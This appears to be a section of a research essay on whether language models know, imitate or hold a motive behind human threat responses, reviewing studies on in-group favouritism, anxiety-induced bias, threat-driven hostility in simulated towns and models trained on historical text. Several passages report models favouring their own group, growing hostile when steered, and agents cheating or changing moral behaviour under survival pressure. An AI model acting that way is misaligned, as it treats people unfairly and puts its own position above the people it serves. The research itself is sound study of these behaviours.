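A language model could learn the human response to threat in three senses. It could have *knowledge* of the response, which would let it predict how people react. It could *imitate* the response, giving harsher verdicts of its own when the text suggests danger. Or it could have a *motive* of its own, which would make it treat outsiders worse under threat however someone worded the situation, even when this left it worse off. A model could have the first two without the third, just as an actor can know how a frightened villager talks, and talk that way on stage, without having anything against the next village.

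*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions work by Simmons on "moral mimicry", in which models fit their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. This imitation is easy to mistake for a motive, which should stay the same whoever is asking.

### Us and them

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 56 models write about two thousand sentences each, beginning with "We are" or "They are". The odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 percent higher after "They are". In human-written web text, the odds were 68 and 69 percent higher.

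The bias seems to come from the training text. When the researchers trained some of the models further on tweets by American partisans, the models' figures rose from 86 and 82 percent to 361 and 550 percent. After removing the tweets that praised the writer's own side or attacked the other side, they trained one small model on the rest, and its bias did not increase.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. The test is also weak evidence about conditional morality, because nobody varied the conditions and "they" could refer to anyone. One of the test sentences was about a company that charges for research.

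Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested much newer models on decisions in which helping others meant giving up points. Eight agents, each run by a language model, belonged to two groups with arbitrary names. After ten rounds of play, an agent could keep ten points or give some to a member of each group. In one experiment, Chen controlled how the agents had seen others behave by writing the history of the ten rounds. The table shows how many more points agents gave to the member of their own group.

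| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had shared equally | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most of the models copied whatever they had seen their group do, which is a very pure form of transmitted culture. When GPT-6 Astra agents made their own history, they split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies. They started out fair, so the norm they then observed was fair too. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own. This is the closest of these results to a stable motive, and it points away from exclusivism. It may well come from the developer's later training.

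Chen also tested something close to an evoked response. For five rounds, the other group robbed, blamed and excluded the agent's group. If the models had a general tendency to rally when attacked, favouritism should have risen. It rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o but fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1, with no general effect across the fifteen OpenAI models. When agents could join a neutral third group, all the GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra agents gave up three of their ten points to leave their own group. GPT-6 Astra agents reported feeling much closer to their group after the attacks but treated members they had never met exactly as before, so their reports matched the human pattern much better than their decisions did.

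### Frightening text

Other experiments change the mood of the text that a model reads before it answers. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, studied six models that gave consistent answers to an anxiety questionnaire. Before some questions, they inserted a passage of about 100 words on either something that supposedly made the writer anxious or a neutral fact. For example, one story involved a grandfather and his grandson, and the model had to say which of them had been uncomfortable using a phone. The story gave no clue, so an unbiased model would answer that nobody can tell.

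Compared with no passage, anxious passages multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 and neutral passages by about 2.0, so most of the effect came from adding any text. Passages that raised a model's anxiety score more produced slightly more bias, except in GPT-4 and Claude-1. GPT-4's training data had included the bias test, so its good behaviour on it may mean little. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) likewise reports cases where morally irrelevant text made models behave immorally. An experiment on threat therefore needs a comparison with harmless text of the same length.

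Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, simulated three days in a town of 25 characters, all run by a language model and divided into two arbitrary groups. Some characters felt that the other group threatened their safety and resources, some that it threatened their values and traditions, and some felt both or neither. By the study's estimates, a threat to safety and resources raised the rate of hostile acts by about 39 percent, and a threat to values raised it by about 17 percent. Both together raised it by about 40 percent, so a threat to values added almost nothing when characters already felt that their safety and resources were threatened. Friendly contact between the groups was followed by less hostility.

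This looks much like the response that Buchanan and Powell expect of people. But the researchers had repeatedly told the characters things such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B." Anyone continuing a story about such a character would probably make him hostile, so imitation is enough to explain the result. The experiment also skipped the step from a sign of danger to a feeling of threat, which is much of what an evolved mechanism would do. Moral language about harm and fairness increased along with language about loyalty and authority, so the characters didn't simply adopt a narrower morality.

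The researchers also looked inside the model and found separate patterns of activity for threats to safety, threats to values, and hostility. Strengthening the hostility pattern raised the average hostility of the model's responses from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Strengthening either threat pattern also raised hostility, but much less. So the link between threat and hostility exists inside the model and affects what it writes. That doesn't make the link a motive, since there is no evidence that it would persist once the threatening text was gone. Abdurahman and colleagues chose Mistral models because ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility, which suggests that developers can train much of the imitation away.

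Experiments on scarcity mostly put the agent itself at risk. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that some models pursued the highest payoff in most situations, while others changed their moral behaviour under survival pressure or when their opponents didn't cooperate. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) compares scarce, moderate and abundant resources, which is a good way to test whether behaviour changes abruptly or gradually. But an agent that cheats when it is about to run out of resources may only be protecting itself, not favouring a group. No experiment seems to vary the risk of infectious disease and measure how a model's moral judgments change.

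### Models of the past

Some researchers have tried to use old texts to teach models how morality changes. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and made two models for each of nine centuries to represent the people of that time. Other AI systems then had to keep up with the changing preferences of these models, or predict how those preferences would change next.

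The forecasting methods continue a trend. If a preference scores 0.2 in one century and 0.5 in the next, a straight-line forecast for the century after that is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. Forecasting didn't clearly help. The best score on the prediction task, 31.7, went to a method that only adjusted to current preferences, while the forecasting methods scored between 29.8 and 31.3 with the same training technique. With another technique, forecasting scored 29.5 and adjusting to current preferences scored 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and concede that their stand-ins reflect historical trends in values only to a limited degree. One likely reason is that they started from Llama 3, a modern model, and trained it further on old text, so modern attitudes remained.

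Newer projects avoid this by training models from scratch on text from before a certain date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before 1913. Talkie, a larger model, was trained on 260 billion from before 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a similar model trained on old Polish texts, describes a series called Ranke-4B with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. Comparing models from such a series would show how written attitudes changed across two world wars and a depression, but not whether danger or new ideas caused the changes.

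These models are also imperfect evidence of what people in the past believed. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 121 people talk to Talkie and predict its moral verdicts, for instance on married women taking paid jobs. Afterwards, participants rated people of a century ago as valuing kindness and honesty less (4.7 out of 7, down from 5.5). This shows that the model can change people's picture of the past, but Yakura and colleagues warn that it doesn't establish what people then believed. The surviving texts are a partial and uneven record. Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 doesn't solve the problem, because its answers still reflect later knowledge. In *Chronologic*, a test of how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only on historical text were best at judging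 which answers were likely for the period, while commercial models wrote better answers of their own, though none was fully persuasive.

### Trends and response rules

We can't use a trend to predict what people would value under conditions absent from the record. Suppose tolerance rose by ten points in each of three decades while a country grew richer. Extending the trend gives another ten points in the next decade, whether the country keeps getting richer or goes to war. A response rule would give a different prediction for each case. ProgressGym's forecasts extrapolate *A* in the formula *A* = *f*(*M*, *C*, *L*) without using *C*, the conditions.

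Reversals are a good test of whether a model has learned more than the trend. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models how people in 40 countries would have answered survey questions in particular years between about 1999 and 2023. They compared the answers with the World Values Survey on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. The models placed most countries fairly close to their latest surveyed position. But in the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models captured only about 45 to 68 percent of the movement. They also predicted movement in countries that had barely changed.

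Four models were each tested on six countries that had reversed direction, and they reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases. For Zimbabwe, Claude Opus 4.8 reversed direction at the right time but moved only 19 percent of the real distance. Mistakes also vary by country. On the importance of religion, *ChronoCulture* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B underestimated change in the United States, missed it in Australia, got its direction wrong in India and exaggerated it in South Korea.

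We would expect this result from models that had learned where countries stand and which way the world has mostly been moving. It doesn't prove that they lack a response rule, because Daryani and colleagues gave them only the country and the year. A model might have learned how people respond to an economic collapse but fail to connect this with the date. The survey scales also measure many things besides attitudes to outsiders.

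In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained models on how groups in China and the United States had answered two earlier surveys, then had them predict the answers in the next one, from 2017 or 2018. For Chinese groups, one model scored 59.8 percent when given only details such as a group's age, education and income. Training on past answers raised this to 71.2 percent, and adding information about news events raised it to 81.8 percent.

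That is encouraging, but the study didn't compare these methods with simply repeating each group's previous answer, which would often be right. The models date from years after the surveys, so their training data may include the results. One of the events was the Chinese Communist Party's 19th National Congress, which tells people what to value as well as changing how they live.

### A test with held-out conditions

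To show that a model had learned the response rule, researchers would need it to correctly predict attitudes for combinations of conditions and culture held out of its training. No published study appears to have done this. Pi and colleagues come closest, but the later survey and the questions they held out came from countries already in the models' training data.

A made-up example shows what the test could distinguish. The figures are the shares of people who favour helping outsiders.

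| | Safe years | Dangerous years |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | 70% | 40% |
| Region B | 50% | Held out |

Suppose Region B's religion teaches people to shelter strangers in hard times, and the true figure for its dangerous years is 60 percent. A model that had learned only the region's usual answer would predict 50. One that assumed danger has the same effect everywhere would subtract 30 points, as in Region A, and predict 20. To predict 60 except by luck, a model would need to have learned, perhaps from other places with similar teachings, how tradition alters the response to danger. It would have to get many such cases right to rule out luck.

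Models with a training cut-off date make a real version of this test possible. Talkie's training text ends before 1930, so it contains nothing about the Second World War. Yakura and colleagues took some of their questions from American opinion polls that began in 1936, so researchers can compare its predictions with real answers. They could describe the rationing, employment and casualties of 1942 to the model, without saying what people thought, and ask it how the public would answer. They could also give it an equally long description of a peaceful 1942. If it predicted the wartime polls equally well from both descriptions, it would not be using the conditions described.

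Even success would be limited evidence about unprecedented conditions, because text from before 1930 already covers the First World War extensively. Researchers could learn more by inventing societies and choosing their response rule. They could train a small model on stories from moderately safe and moderately dangerous societies, then test it on extreme ones. This would show whether such models can ever extend a rule beyond their training conditions, but not whether the models have the right rule for people.

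The same descriptions could help researchers distinguish a model's knowledge from imitation and motive. They could ask the model how the public would answer, then ask for its own verdict, and then have it divide something it could otherwise keep, as Chen did. If the model predicted the wartime polls well but gave the same verdicts and made the same decisions in war and peace, it would have learned the human rule without following it.
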